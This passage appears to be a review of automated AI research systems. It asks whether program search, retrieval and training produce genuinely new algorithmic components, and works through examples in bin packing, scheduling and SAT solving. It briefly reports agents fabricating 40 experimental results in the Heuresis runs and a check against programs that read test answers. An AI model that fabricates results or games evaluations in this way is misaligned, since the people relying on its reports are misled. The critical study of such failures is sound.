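2. Search: a second model searches the web, including research databases, and summarizes the results of each query in under 300 words.
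3. Write: a third model proposes three to ten ideas, rates them, and writes up the best with pseudocode. Its prompt favours easy ideas early in the run and ambitious ones later.
4. Code: a model edits the program, which may span several files, and another has about five attempts to fix any errors.
5. Evaluate: the computer runs the program for up to 30 minutes and scores it. A program that still crashes gets zero.
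6. Select: a database of up to 25 programs supplies the next one to improve, along with five others as inspiration.

DeepEvolve is a retrieval-grounded system whose literature set changes every round, but the model that writes the proposal receives short summaries instead of the papers. On a task about the stability of mRNA vaccines, the debugging step raised the share of programs that ran from 13% to 99%.

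Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the research on two of their nine tasks: predicting the side effects of drugs from their molecular structure, and packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii.

| Task | Starting program | Best without research | Best with research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular prediction | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Circle packing | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |

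On the molecular task, the search without research stalled almost immediately. Its best program was a direct revision of the starting one. Only 24% of the programs it kept beat the starting score, compared with 100% of those kept by the search with research.

This is some evidence that retrieval helps, but the two versions differ in more than the retrieved text. Turning off the research also removes the planning and the written proposal. The version without research was an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, so it may also have lacked the debugger and the multi-file editing. Liu and colleagues give a single best score for each version, so the difference of 0.018 could partly be luck. A cleaner test would keep all six modules and have the search module return nothing.

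The winning molecular program gained its advantage from two known techniques that DeepEvolve added to the starting algorithm, which looks for the part of a molecule that explains a prediction. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same item in similar ways, and motif-aware masking hides recurring chemical groups and trains the network to reconstruct them. DeepEvolve also used known techniques in the other tasks. It applied low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune language models with less compute, to a task on patent phrases, and Krylov subspace methods, a standard family of numerical solvers, to an equation from fluid dynamics. The combinations may well be new, and they improved the scores, but these examples show no sign of a new component. Retrieval helped by supplying good parts to recombine, which is consistent with the sceptical argument.

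The paper's largest reported gain is a 666% improvement in circle packing, from 0.389 to 2.981. The starting program was built to pack exactly 26 circles, but the task averaged results for 26 to 32 circles, and the program often produced invalid packings for the other numbers. Most of the gain therefore came from getting the program to produce valid packings. The search without research achieved 2.346 points of the 2.592-point gain, or about 90%. The final score is also hard to reconcile with other results. The radii in AlphaEvolve's packing of 32 circles, a record when it appeared, totaled 2.937, and the best total for fewer circles can't be higher than the best for 32. An average of 2.981 would therefore require beating that record by a wide margin, so the score may not be a plain average, or some circles may have overlapped slightly.

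Across all nine tasks the median improvement was 6.9%, and on two of them it was below 0.5%.

Liu and colleagues also report that the new algorithms are more original than the starting ones, based on ratings from a language model, o3-mini, that searched the web first. The same model had written the proposals, using a prompt that lists a "novel combination of well-known techniques" among the questions to ask about originality. An algorithm could therefore be rated highly even if it only recombines known techniques, and automatic judges are unreliable in any case.

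*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to published papers. Its eight agents take a recent AI paper, find its code and data, reproduce its main result and then try to beat it. The idea-generation stage includes a literature search. The system improved the scores of the models in 105 papers by an average of nearly 10%, taking about five hours per paper. One agent only checks for invalid gains, such as those from a program that has access to the test answers.

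Li and colleagues say that the changes included new architectures and redesigned algorithms as well as routine tuning. Getting better scores with 105 models is a large practical advance over DeepEvolve's nine tasks. But the goal in each case was to beat the paper's score, and a known trick that its authors hadn't tried would be enough. Specialists would have to go through the changes one by one to find out how many of the 105 models contain a new component.

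### A packing rule for a problem nobody had studied

Specialists have closely examined some results of program search, starting with FunSearch's rules for online bin packing. In this problem, items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard heuristic, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

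Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what FunSearch's rules do. The simpler rule packs items of size 20 to 100 into bins of capacity 150. Its code is a list of thresholds, several of which have no effect. If an item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin, the rule puts it there, roughly preferring the tightest fit. Otherwise, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, so it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units.

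Suppose an item of size 60 arrives, and two open bins have 75 and 90 units free. Best fit puts the item in the first bin, which wastes the remaining 15 units because no item is smaller than 20. FunSearch's rule uses the second bin and leaves 30 units, which a later item can use. Over 500 items, the rule does about 2% better than best fit on average. With fewer than 90 items it does worse, presumably because items that fit the gaps don't arrive in time.

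The forbidden gap may well be a new component. It works, and Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on this version of the problem, in which the packer knows the distribution of sizes and the smallest size is well above zero. Earlier work on known distributions mostly considered sizes that start at zero, where small gaps remain usable. A similar idea may exist for a related packing problem, but on this evidence, program search without retrieval can produce a working component that was not in the literature.

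The rule is weak evidence of inventiveness, however, because nobody had tried to solve the problem before, and a component is easier to invent when others have spent little effort looking for one. Once Herrmann and Pallez understood the rule, they designed their own version with two adjustable parameters, which was simpler, performed better and applied to a wider range of sizes. They conclude that these instances are fairly easy, and that the case for a mathematical discovery rested on a mistaken belief that people had already studied them.

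FunSearch's other packing rule is much stranger. For each bin it calculates a score from the item's size $s$, the free space $b$ and the capacity $c$, which simplifies to

$$\frac{(c-b)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2(s+1)}{s^3}$$

It then makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly. Last, it subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, so a bin's priority depends on which bin comes before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could not explain this subtraction from the code and had to run several sets of experiments to find out what it did.

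A human designer would have had little reason to try that subtraction, so it may well be new. It differs from the proposals in earlier sections, which mostly combined named techniques. Because the loop keeps whatever scores well, it can keep an accident that no paper would suggest. But such accidents are hard for anyone else to use. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited FunSearch, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on its packing rules.

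Evolved rules can also fit their training problems too closely. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared several such rules with five hand-designed heuristics on 12 sets of packing problems. According to Herrmann and Pallez, many of the evolved rules performed poorly outside narrow groups of similar problems.

### Two rules built on EDD and MDD

Scheduling to minimize total tardiness is a harder test of novelty than this version of bin packing, because researchers have worked on it for decades. Çetinkaya and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model, without retrieval, and ran the loop from three starting rules. The run that started from the shortest-job-first rule produced nothing useful, and the other two produced EDD Challenger (EDDC) and MDD Challenger (MDDC).

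The table shows how far each rule's total tardiness was above the optimum on average, in percent. PSK is a human-designed heuristic from 1993.

| Jobs | EDD | EDDC | MDD | MDDC | PSK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46.61 | 12.83 | 1.86 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 59.57 | 28.12 | 1.81 | 1.52 | 1.79 |
| 200 | 62.98 | 52.02 | 2.07 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 500 | 127.50 | 271.75 | 48.75 | 48.40 | 48.74 |

(The averages for 500 jobs are so high partly because some of those problems have almost no tardiness in the best schedule, so a short delay becomes a huge percentage.)

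EDDC starts with the jobs in order of due date, then swaps the last two if the earlier one would still finish on time. Çetinkaya and colleagues compare this to conditions that Emmons published in 1969 and call it a rediscovery of classic scheduling principles.

However, it is unclear what the tested program did. The published pseudocode swaps two jobs only if the later one has the earlier due date, which can't happen in a list sorted by due date, so EDDC as printed would always give the same schedule as EDD. The two rules had very different results, so the tested program must have contained something else, and nobody can judge its novelty from the description. EDDC was also about twice as far from the optimum as EDD on problems with 500 jobs, after training on problems with 25.

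MDDC is easier to assess. It replaces MDD's index, $\max(d, t + p)$, with

$$\max(d,\; t + 1.1p)\left(1 + \frac{\rho^2}{1 + \rho^2}\right) + \frac{p}{t + \bar{p}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{p}{t + p_{\max}}$$

where $d$, $p$ and $t$ are again the due date, processing time and current time, and $\bar{p}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the average and the longest processing times among the waiting jobs. The generated code also caps $\rho$ at 1, which has no effect because $\rho$ can never exceed 1.

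In the example from the background section, job A needs 8 hours and is due at hour 4, and job B needs 2 hours and is due at hour 5. At time 0, job A has $\rho = 1$, so its value is 8.8 × 1.5 + 8/5 = 14.8. Job B has $\rho = 0.25$, so its value is 5 × 1.059 + 2/5 = 5.7. MDDC runs B first, as MDD does.

All three changes penalize long jobs. The factor of 1.1 appeared in round 304, lowered the average tardiness, and became the basis for many later programs. The other two changes fade as $t$ grows, so for most of a long schedule MDDC is close to MDD with processing times increased by 10%. A scheduler who derived the rule from the problem would not have written the last term this way, because it has no units and everything before it is a time. Switching from hours to minutes multiplies the rest of the formula by 60 but leaves this term unchanged, so MDDC could put the same jobs in a different order.

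Çetinkaya and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a six-job example in which MDDC finds the best possible schedule, with a total tardiness of 141, and MDD gets 144. The difference comes entirely from how MDD breaks a tie. MDD gives three jobs the same priority at the start, and the version used in the example happened to pick the longest. If it had broken ties in favour of the shorter job, MDD would also have reached 141.

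The overall gain is small. During training, average tardiness fell by 0.16%, from 4,362 to 4,355. MDDC beat MDD on average at every problem size but lost narrowly to PSK at 200 jobs.

Çetinkaya and colleagues say that some of MDDC's operations do not appear in any existing heuristic, and they published it as a new rule. This counts in its favour if the test is whether specialists would publish something as a contribution, but much of the paper's interest lies in how the rule was found. MDDC's preference for short jobs is one of the oldest ideas in scheduling. The paper doesn't report what happens when each term is removed, so nobody knows which of the unusual operations affect its performance. MDDC is best described as an adjusted version of a known rule, with a better score.

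### Checking discovered rules against 60 solvers

Sun and colleagues tried more systematically to establish novelty. Their system, AutoModSAT, rewrites parts of a solver for the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to determine whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A modern solver gives a variable a value, works out the consequences, and repeats this until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a clause (a small logical condition) that rules out the same mistake, and backs up. It uses heuristics to make many of its decisions, such as which variable to try next and when to abandon the current attempt and restart.

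Leading solvers are too large and tangled for a model to edit reliably. Sun and colleagues therefore took an older solver, MiniSat, added one technique, and divided the code into parts, with seven heuristics in separate functions. The model DeepSeek-V3 had 50 attempts to improve these functions for each of 11 sets of problems. Its prompt contained the solver's code but no papers.

The improvements were often large. On a set of 20 problems about allocating a processor's registers, the starting solver solved about 6, a tuned version of the leading solver Kissat about 8, and AutoModSAT's solver 18. AutoModSAT had the best overall results on 8 of the 11 sets, even against tuned competitors. Sun and colleagues verified every solution and every proof that no solution exists. But the rules were specialized. The solver AutoModSAT optimized for cryptography problems solved none of the 20 register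 problems.

To check novelty, the researchers collected 60 solvers that placed in the top ten of the main competition between 2020 and 2025. A language model extracted the heuristics from each solver's code and sorted them into the same seven categories. It then compared each discovered rule with the heuristics in its category and answered yes or no on whether they shared an idea or mechanism. Human experts examined the cases where the answer was yes.

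All seven rules shared an idea with at least one existing solver. The experts confirmed only that none of the implementations was completely the same as an existing one, and Sun and colleagues concluded that some of the heuristics were new. That test is easy to pass, because two programmers who implement the same published idea will rarely write identical code. Sun and colleagues also describe two of the rules as unprecedented, although their own check found solvers with similar ideas for both.

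In other ways the check is too narrow. The experts looked only at matches the model had found, so they could not catch any it missed. The collection contained code from successful recent solvers, so it could lack a heuristic that had already appeared in a paper or an older solver. Still, this method is better than rating a text for originality, because it compares specific rules with specific predecessors.

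Sun and colleagues found that the rules were mostly hybrids that combine several conditions where the original had one. The restart rule is a good example. It uses literal block distance, a measure of how useful a learned clause is likely to be, where a lower number is better. The rule keeps two running averages of recent values:

$$F \leftarrow 0.9F + 0.1x, \qquad S \leftarrow 0.99S + 0.01x$$

Here $x$ is the latest value. The fast average $F$ follows recent values, and the slow average $S$ follows the longer run. If $F/S$ is above 1.2, recent clauses have been much worse than usual, so the solver restarts from the beginning. If the ratio is between 1 and 1.2, it goes back halfway. Otherwise it goes back one decision. Suppose the solver is 40 decisions deep and $S = 5$. It goes back to the start if $F = 6.5$, to decision 20 if $F = 5.5$, and to decision 39 if $F = 4.5$.

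The comparison of recent and long-run clause quality is much older than AutoModSAT. Sun and colleagues associate this style of restart with the solver Glucose and cite a description of it from 2012. The model's prompt already contained the idea, because the starting code restarted when 0.8 times the average of the last 50 values exceeded the average of all values. Going back only part of the way is also old, since Ramos, van der Tak and Heule described a form of it in 2011. Using the ratio to decide how far to go back may be new. It links two known parts, and whether that link counts as a component is a matter of judgement.

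The clearest candidate for a new component is in a different function, which decides when to restart. It lowers the threshold by 30% if the solver's estimate of its own progress has barely changed. The researchers did not find this use of the estimate in any of the 60 solvers. The estimate was already in the starting code, but that doesn't settle whether the component is new, because MDD also consists of familiar quantities used in a new way.

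There is no evidence yet that the component works. Sun and colleagues tested their framework with parts removed, such as the automatic improvement of prompts, but they did not test a discovered rule with one of its conditions removed. The progress factor could account for much of the gain, or it could have no effect, like the redundant cap in MDDC. An easy test would be to delete the condition and run the solver again on the same problems, then search the literature only if performance dropped.

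### How the starting code narrows the search

In the scheduling experiment, the starting rule largely determined the result. The run that began with EDD lowered its average tardiness from about 6,400 to 4,680 over 10,000 rounds, while MDD scored 4,362 before any search. So the run that started from EDD never found a rule as good as MDD, which researchers published in 1982 and which may well have been in the model's training data. The model was small and old by current standards, but it had thousands of attempts, and turning EDD into MDD only requires replacing the due date with a maximum of two terms.

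Huang and colleagues studied this dependence by measuring which parts of a prompt most influence the code a model writes. Their method traces each output token's score backward through the network and divides it among the input tokens. The example code and the strategy instructions attached to it had the strongest influence. Huang and colleagues also showed that the choice of example restricts the region the model searches. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues had earlier deleted papers from the prompt for a similar purpose.

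Huang and colleagues then put established algorithms into the prompt as starting points. The task was to find the best input to an unknown function by trying inputs and observing the results. The prompt never named the test functions, so the model couldn't recall a solution designed for them. The search kept one program, generated one variant at a time, and replaced the original if the variant was better. With the established algorithms in the prompt, this simple search achieved the best average rank against six other methods, some of them much more elaborate, in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that plain random sampling can compete with complex evolutionary searches on several tasks. Much of the success of program search may therefore come from the starting material rather than the search.

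Pretraining may also narrow the search, as good starting code does. *Re-evaluating LLM-based Heuristic Search* (2025) asked a model to build a complete program for packing boxes in three dimensions. The model could change any part of the program, but it spent nearly all its effort on the function that scores possible placements. The researchers attributed this partly to biases from pretraining, which can rule out other approaches too early. Earlier systems had usually let the model change only the scoring function, so removing that restriction made less difference than one might expect.

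These findings suggest a trade-off for systems that add retrieval to program search. A strong published algorithm in the prompt should raise the score quickly, but the programs that follow will probably be variants of it. A new kind of program is likely to be slow, badly tuned or full of errors in its first round, yet it would have to compete with a polished one immediately. Islands offer some protection by letting weak programs develop separately for a while. DeepEvolve goes further and chooses some of its inspirations both for their scores and for how much their code differs from the rest. Another option is to start each island from a different published algorithm. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, different literature sets similarly led to more varied proposals.

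## Sampling and training methods meant to move models away from known work

Giving a model different papers or different starting code makes its output more varied, but doesn't determine how the model uses that material. Some researchers have tried to influence this directly by picking unusual combinations of ideas for the model, rewarding variety during a search, or training the model on the results of experiments.

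### Picking combinations that researchers are unlikely to reach

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampler instead of the language model to choose which ideas to combine. The sampler looks for research directions that make sense given the literature but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. The researchers built it from 16,068 papers about language models, published between 2017 and 2025. A language model summarized each paper's methods and split the summary into short statements, each describing one technique and its purpose. The researchers then grouped the resulting 82,255 statements into 273 clusters of similar meaning, which they call idea atoms. The average paper contains 3.38 atoms.

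One neural network scores coherence, meaning how plausibly a set of atoms belongs in a single paper. It learned from real papers to predict each atom from the ones listed before it. For a set $S$ of atoms $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the score is the average log probability:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

If the network gives three atoms probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, their coherence is about −2.3.

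A second network scores a combination's availability, or how well it suits existing researchers. To train it, the researchers split the atoms in each author's papers into two groups, and the network learned to match groups from the same author. To score a new combination, the system compares it with 39,791 authors and takes the median similarity among the ten closest. Using the median prevents one author with very broad interests from making a combination look available when no wider community works on it. Unavailability, $U$, is the negative of this score.

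The sampler converts both scores to $z$-scores (the number of standard deviations above the average candidate) and ranks combinations by

$$F_\beta(S) = (1 - \beta)\, z_C(S) + \beta\, z_U(S)$$

Suppose one combination is very coherent but familiar, with $z_C = 2$ and $z_U = -1$, and another has $z_C = 0.5$ and $z_U = 1.5$. With β = 0, the first ranks higher. With β = 0.7, the value Artiles and colleagues chose, the first scores −0.1 and the second 1.2. They ranked all 3.35 million sets of three atoms this way and kept the top 300. Claude Opus 4.7 then turned each set into a short proposal that had to use all three atoms. It received no retrieved papers, but the descriptions of the atoms served much the same purpose as a literature set.

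To test the scores, the researchers rebuilt the whole system from papers published before 2025 and ranked 1.14 million combinations. They checked how many of the top 10,000 appeared in papers from 2025. The 2025 papers contained 2,424 different combinations, including 1,411 whose three atoms had never appeared together in an earlier paper in the collection.

| Weight on unavailability (β) | 2025 combinations found | Never combined before |
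|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected from random ranking | 21 | 12 |

Coherence alone is a good predictor of what researchers will combine next. Adding a moderate weight on unavailability finds more of the combinations that are new, though the best setting found only 40 of the 1,411. At β = 0.6 the method did barely better than chance, and the sampler that produced the proposals used 0.7, so the strongest evidence supports a milder version of the method. As with other tests against later papers, a low score doesn't show that the more extreme combinations are bad.

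The sampler's proposals were more varied than Claude's. Artiles and colleagues measured variety by the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a collection contains, here judged by shared atoms. The sampler's 300 proposals scored 225. When Claude picked the atoms itself in 300 separate calls, the score was 57. Having Claude choose all 300 sets in one prompt, where it could see its earlier choices, raised the score to 198 and removed most of the sampler's advantage. Random sets scored 250.

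Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the sampler's ideas and Claude's the same average score for overall quality, 4.03, and gave the random sets 3.75. With only ten ideas per method, none of these differences means much. An automated research system then carried out all 40 ideas, and a language model ranked the sampler's reports highest on average, ahead of Claude's. Two of Claude's ten ideas were originally about interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), but eight of its ten final reports were about it. None of the sampler's ideas shifted toward interpretability during the experiments, which is a small sign that an unusual starting idea can last through a long research process.

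These results concern rarer combinations of known components. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their system "can only recombine concepts already present in the literature". Every atom comes from a cluster supported by at least seven papers, so the vocabulary excludes techniques that only one paper has used. The test on 2025 papers could not have detected a new component either, because the researchers matched the content of those papers to the old atoms. A new component could enter only at the final step, when a language model has to make three unrelated atoms work together, but nobody has checked the proposals for new components. A retrieval-grounded system could use the same two scores to choose its papers, and would then have the same opportunity to introduce a new component.

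### Searching for quality and variety together

Unusual ideas are easy to produce if they don't have to work, so a search should be judged by how much quality it loses in exchange for novelty. Suppose an evaluator scores four ideas from 0 to 10 for quality and novelty. Idea A gets 9 and 2, B gets 7 and 4, C gets 4 and 7, and D gets 6 and 3. D is worse than B on both scores, so there is no reason to prefer it. A, B and C form the quality-novelty frontier, the set of ideas that no other idea beats on one score without losing on the other. A search that produces more ideas like C has moved along the frontier. To extend the frontier, it would have to find a better combination, such as an idea with 8 for quality and 6 for novelty.

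*Heuresis* (2026) compared six search strategies on this basis, in 3,222 scored runs covering language model pretraining, reinforcement learning, and unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data). The greedy strategy builds on the best idea so far. MAP-Elites keeps the best idea of each type, Go-Explore branches out from promising earlier ideas, and a fourth uses separate islands, as FunSearch does. The last two, Curiosity and Omni, favour ideas that differ from what the search has already tried.

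The choice of strategy affected the quality, variety and novelty of the ideas, but none of the six strategies extended the frontier. No idea was rated "Original". Only a few were rated "Minor Similarity" to earlier work, and just one of those ranked in the top ten for quality. Zero original ideas in 3,222 would put the true rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence if the ideas were independent, but later ideas build on earlier ones, so the uncertainty is larger.

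Like embedding distance, a rating of overall similarity can miss a single new component, and the new ideas had to compete with recipes tuned for years. On the other hand, the search for quality led to cheating. The researchers confirmed 40 fabricated results in 1,628 runs. If they had missed these results, some might have looked like an extension of the frontier.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions from AI agents that design machine learning methods, taking the best of three attempts for each pairing of a model and a task. After manual review, only three still counted as novel. In all three, the agent noticed something specific about the task and used familiar components in a way that standard approaches would not suggest, but it did not invent a new technical primitive. That is close to the definition of recombination, although reframing a problem well can be more useful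 than inventing a new component.

*When AI Designs AI* (2026) described each method by the option used for each module of the algorithm. Of the agents' methods, 45.3% matched a human method in every module, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest one in a single module. The rest, about a quarter, differed in at least two. These figures depend on how finely the modules are described, because two methods can share a description and still differ in a detail that matters. The agents also repeated themselves, with runs of up to ten successive solutions covering a median of only 3.5 different descriptions.

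In *IDEAgent* (2026), agents repeatedly revise each research idea, using feedback on several aspects of quality to fix weak points. To avoid repetition, they also compare each new proposal with finished ideas, earlier versions of those ideas, and rejected proposals. The paper measures success by Yield, the size of the largest set of ideas that all pass a quality threshold and all differ enough from one another. If a system writes six ideas, four pass the threshold, and two of those four are near-duplicates, its Yield is 3.

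Over 32 computer science topics, IDEAgent's Yield was 3.89 times that of the best competing system. IDEAgent scored above zero on eight times as many topics, so the competitor did so on at most four. The large ratio therefore partly reflects a threshold that the competitor rarely met. More importantly, Yield compares the ideas with each other and not with the literature, so ten well-written proposals for ten different published methods would have a Yield of 10. *EvoGens* (2026), which evolves a population of ideas, does score novelty, but it uses semantic similarity and describes the score as a proxy that doesn't fully establish scientific usefulness. Neither measure can show whether a search has produced a new component.

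### Letting experiments choose the ideas

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores ideas by experiment instead of using a judge. One language model proposes an idea in words. Another writes ten versions of the code in parallel, with up to two rounds of corrections for any that don't fit the existing program. A GPU cluster runs the first version that fits, and the result becomes the idea's score. The two tasks were pretraining a small language model as quickly as possible and improving GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gets better at mathematics. The models worked from the existing code without retrieving papers.

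In the first experiment, the researchers did not update the models' parameters and used a loop much like program search. Some prompts asked for variants that combined the strengths of successful ideas, and others gave the model a sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. Pretraining time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

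Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the winning mathematics method by removing importance reweighting and clipping from GRPO, which left a basic policy gradient method, and then tuning the settings. This raised accuracy by 21 points without any new component. A language model classed 59% to 96% of the ideas on this task as algorithmic, depending on which model proposed them, but that label only meant that an idea needed new code instead of a change to existing settings.

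Some ideas closely resembled papers published within the previous three months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, suggested giving a model extra reward when its answers to a question differ from one another, which a paper from September 2025 also proposes. If the model had not seen that paper, the idea was P-creative in Boden's terms. But when the system ran its version, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 19.2%. The implementation may have been at fault, but this run provides no evidence of a working new component.

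### Training raises the average but not the best

In the second experiment, Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, the model that proposes ideas, using the experimental results as the reward. They again used GRPO, which generates a group of ideas, here 128 or 256 at a time, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

Average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, and average reward on the pretraining task rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The score of the best idea in each round did not clearly improve on either task.

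The reward for pretraining helps explain why. It was 1 divided by the model's loss (its prediction error), or 0 if the code failed. An idea that matched the starting program's loss of 3.255 earned 0.307, while the best idea from the earlier loop, with a loss of 3.141, would earn 0.318. Avoiding a failure therefore raised the reward by more than 25 times as much as the largest improvement found so far. Reliability alone could account for the whole rise in the average reward. If every working idea only matched the starting program, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would produce the same rise.

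The ideas became less varied at the same time. Two simple changes, swapping one standard normalization layer for another and averaging the model's parameters over successive checkpoints, accounted for 51 of the 128 pretraining ideas in a round at the start and 119 by the end. The model also reasoned for less time before answering. In the first 20 rounds, ideas that came from longer reasoning had failed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so training discouraged longer reasoning.

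Si and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the model results from the previous round, rewarding longer output, and penalizing ideas that shared many words with earlier ones. The researchers stopped each attempt after seeing no clear gain in the early rounds.

*REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a penalty on shared words is too weak. The researchers trained a model to propose software improvements, using the change history of code repositories. The reward was a second model's prediction of how useful each proposal would be. During training, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of variety in the type of method changed by 18% to 29%, as the model kept describing the same few approaches in new ways.

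A more accurate predictor narrowed the range of proposals further. The most common type of method made up 49.1% of proposals with the weakest predictor and 62.5% with the strongest. Better feedback can narrow a search faster because it identifies the currently best type of method more reliably. Unlike in the experiments by Si and colleagues, the best of eight proposals improved on the training task, though only according to the predictor. On other tasks, the best of eight barely changed.

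Zou and colleagues propose lowering the reward for types of method that usually score well, while exempting the best proposal of each type. Suppose two proposals to change a loss function score 0.80 and 0.76, and the only proposal for a new way of modelling users scores 0.74. If the correction for loss functions is 0.05, the scores become 0.80, 0.71 and 0.74, and the user-modelling proposal moves into second place. In tests on a commercial recommender system, this raised the success rate from 68% to 69% with one attempt and from 79% to 83% with three. The researchers derived the corrections from a fixed set of ideas they had already sorted into types. The corrections can make a rare type more common, but they don't specifically reward inventing a new type.

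### Training for the best result

Another option is to change what training maximizes. Suppose one kind of idea always earns a reward of 0.5, while a bolder kind earns 0.9 in 5% of attempts and 0 otherwise. The bolder kind averages only 0.045, so training that maximizes the average reward removes it. Yet 128 attempts at the bolder kind would have a 99.9% chance of earning 0.9 at least once.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents TTT-Discover, which trains a model while it works on a single problem and favours the highest rewards. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes the objective, for a given starting solution, as

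$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward. (This β is unrelated to the weight in the Alien Space sampler.) When β is close to 0, $J_\beta$ is the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. In the example, β = 10 gives the safe kind 0.50 and the bold kind 0.60, so training now prefers the bold one. TTT-Discover adjusts β as it goes, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives too weak a signal once improvements become hard to find.

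*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) modifies this approach by training only a small model that decides what change to try, while a separate model with fixed parameters writes the full solution. This reduces the compute needed for training, but it can't be enough to preserve variety, since Si and colleagues also trained only the model that proposed ideas and still lost variety.

An objective that favours the maximum removes one reason for a model to abandon risky ideas, which might include new components. But it does not reward novelty itself, so a well-tuned known method can still score highest.

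All of these training methods also need a number to maximize, and many research questions have no such number. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to the web. The agents could retrieve literature but engaged with it only superficially. They did all the engineering without help but gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automatic reviewers criticized a study's design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design.

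The researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results, but they scored originality at 3 and 2 out of 4, and no other aspect of the same paper scored higher. According to the summary of their comments, the agents produced new datasets and "some new methods", though the work relied mainly on earlier research. There were only two cases, and the researchers knew that an AI system had produced the work.

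## Deriving methods from first principles by mathematical reasoning

The systems described so far start from something that already exists, such as a set of papers, a program or a list of known techniques, and then change or combine it. First-principles derivation starts from the definition of the problem instead. It has four steps:

1. State the problem formally: what is given, what can be chosen and what to minimize.
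2. Derive a property that good solutions must have.
3. Turn that property into a procedure.
4. Prove that the procedure works, or test it.

The modified due date (MDD) rule is a convenient example because its derivation takes only a few lines.

### Deriving the modified due date rule

The problem is again to order jobs with processing times $p$ and due dates $d$ on one machine to minimize total tardiness. Twenty jobs have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, too many to compare one by one. It is much easier to compare the two possible orders of a pair of neighbouring jobs, $i$ and $j$, that starts at time $t$. In either order the pair occupies the machine from $t$ to $t + p_i + p_j$, so swapping the two jobs leaves every other job's finishing time unchanged and affects only the tardiness of $i$ and $j$.

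A job that finishes at time $C$ has tardiness $\max(0, C - d)$, which equals $\max(d, C) - d$. The pair's total tardiness with $i$ first, and then with $j$ first, is therefore

$$T_{ij} = \max(d_i,\, t + p_i) + \max(d_j,\, t + p_i + p_j) - d_i - d_j$$

$$T_{ji} = \max(d_j,\, t + p_j) + \max(d_i,\, t + p_i + p_j) - d_i - d_j$$

The first term on each line is the MDD index of the job that goes first. Suppose that job $i$ has the smaller index. Lai and Kuo (1996), in *Minimizing Total Tardiness for Single Machine Sequencing*, show that $i$ should then go first by considering two cases:

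- Job $j$ would finish at or after its due date if it went second. The second term of $T_{ij}$ is then $t + p_i + p_j$, and the second term of $T_{ji}$ is at least that large. The first term of $T_{ij}$ is also the smaller one, so $T_{ij} \le T_{ji}$.
- Job $j$ would finish before its due date even if it went second. The second term of $T_{ij}$ is then $d_j$. The first term of $T_{ji}$ is also $d_j$, because $j$ would finish even earlier if it went first. These terms cancel, which leaves $\max(d_i, t + p_i)$ for $T_{ij}$ and $\max(d_i, t + p_i + p_j)$ for $T_{ji}$. The second is at least as large, so again $T_{ij} \le T_{ji}$.

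The job with the smaller $\max(d, t + p)$ should therefore go first, and if the two values are equal, both orders give the same total.

Suppose job A needs 8 hours and is due at hour 5, and job B needs 2 hours and is due at hour 6. At time 0, the earliest due date (EDD) rule runs A first. A finishes 3 hours late and B finishes 4 hours late, for a total of 7 hours. The MDD indices are max(5, 8) = 8 for A and max(6, 2) = 6 for B, so MDD runs B first. B finishes on time and A finishes 5 hours late, for a total of 5 hours.

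A scheduler can turn the property into a procedure by picking the waiting job with the smallest index each time the machine becomes free. Each job's index is then no larger than the next job's, so every neighbouring pair is in the right order.

The derivation also explains the formula. If each job could meet its due date by going first, the one with the earlier due date goes first. If both would be late even in first place, both indices include $t$, so the shorter job goes first. The search that produced MDDC yielded no such explanation for MDDC's extra terms.

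Wilkerson and Irwin's two-list heuristic uses the same property in another form. As Nyirenda states it, if $t$ plus the longer processing time is less than the later due date, the job with the earlier due date goes first, and otherwise the shorter job goes first. For A and B, 0 + 8 is more than 6, so the shorter job, B, goes first.

### Why well-ordered pairs can make a poor schedule

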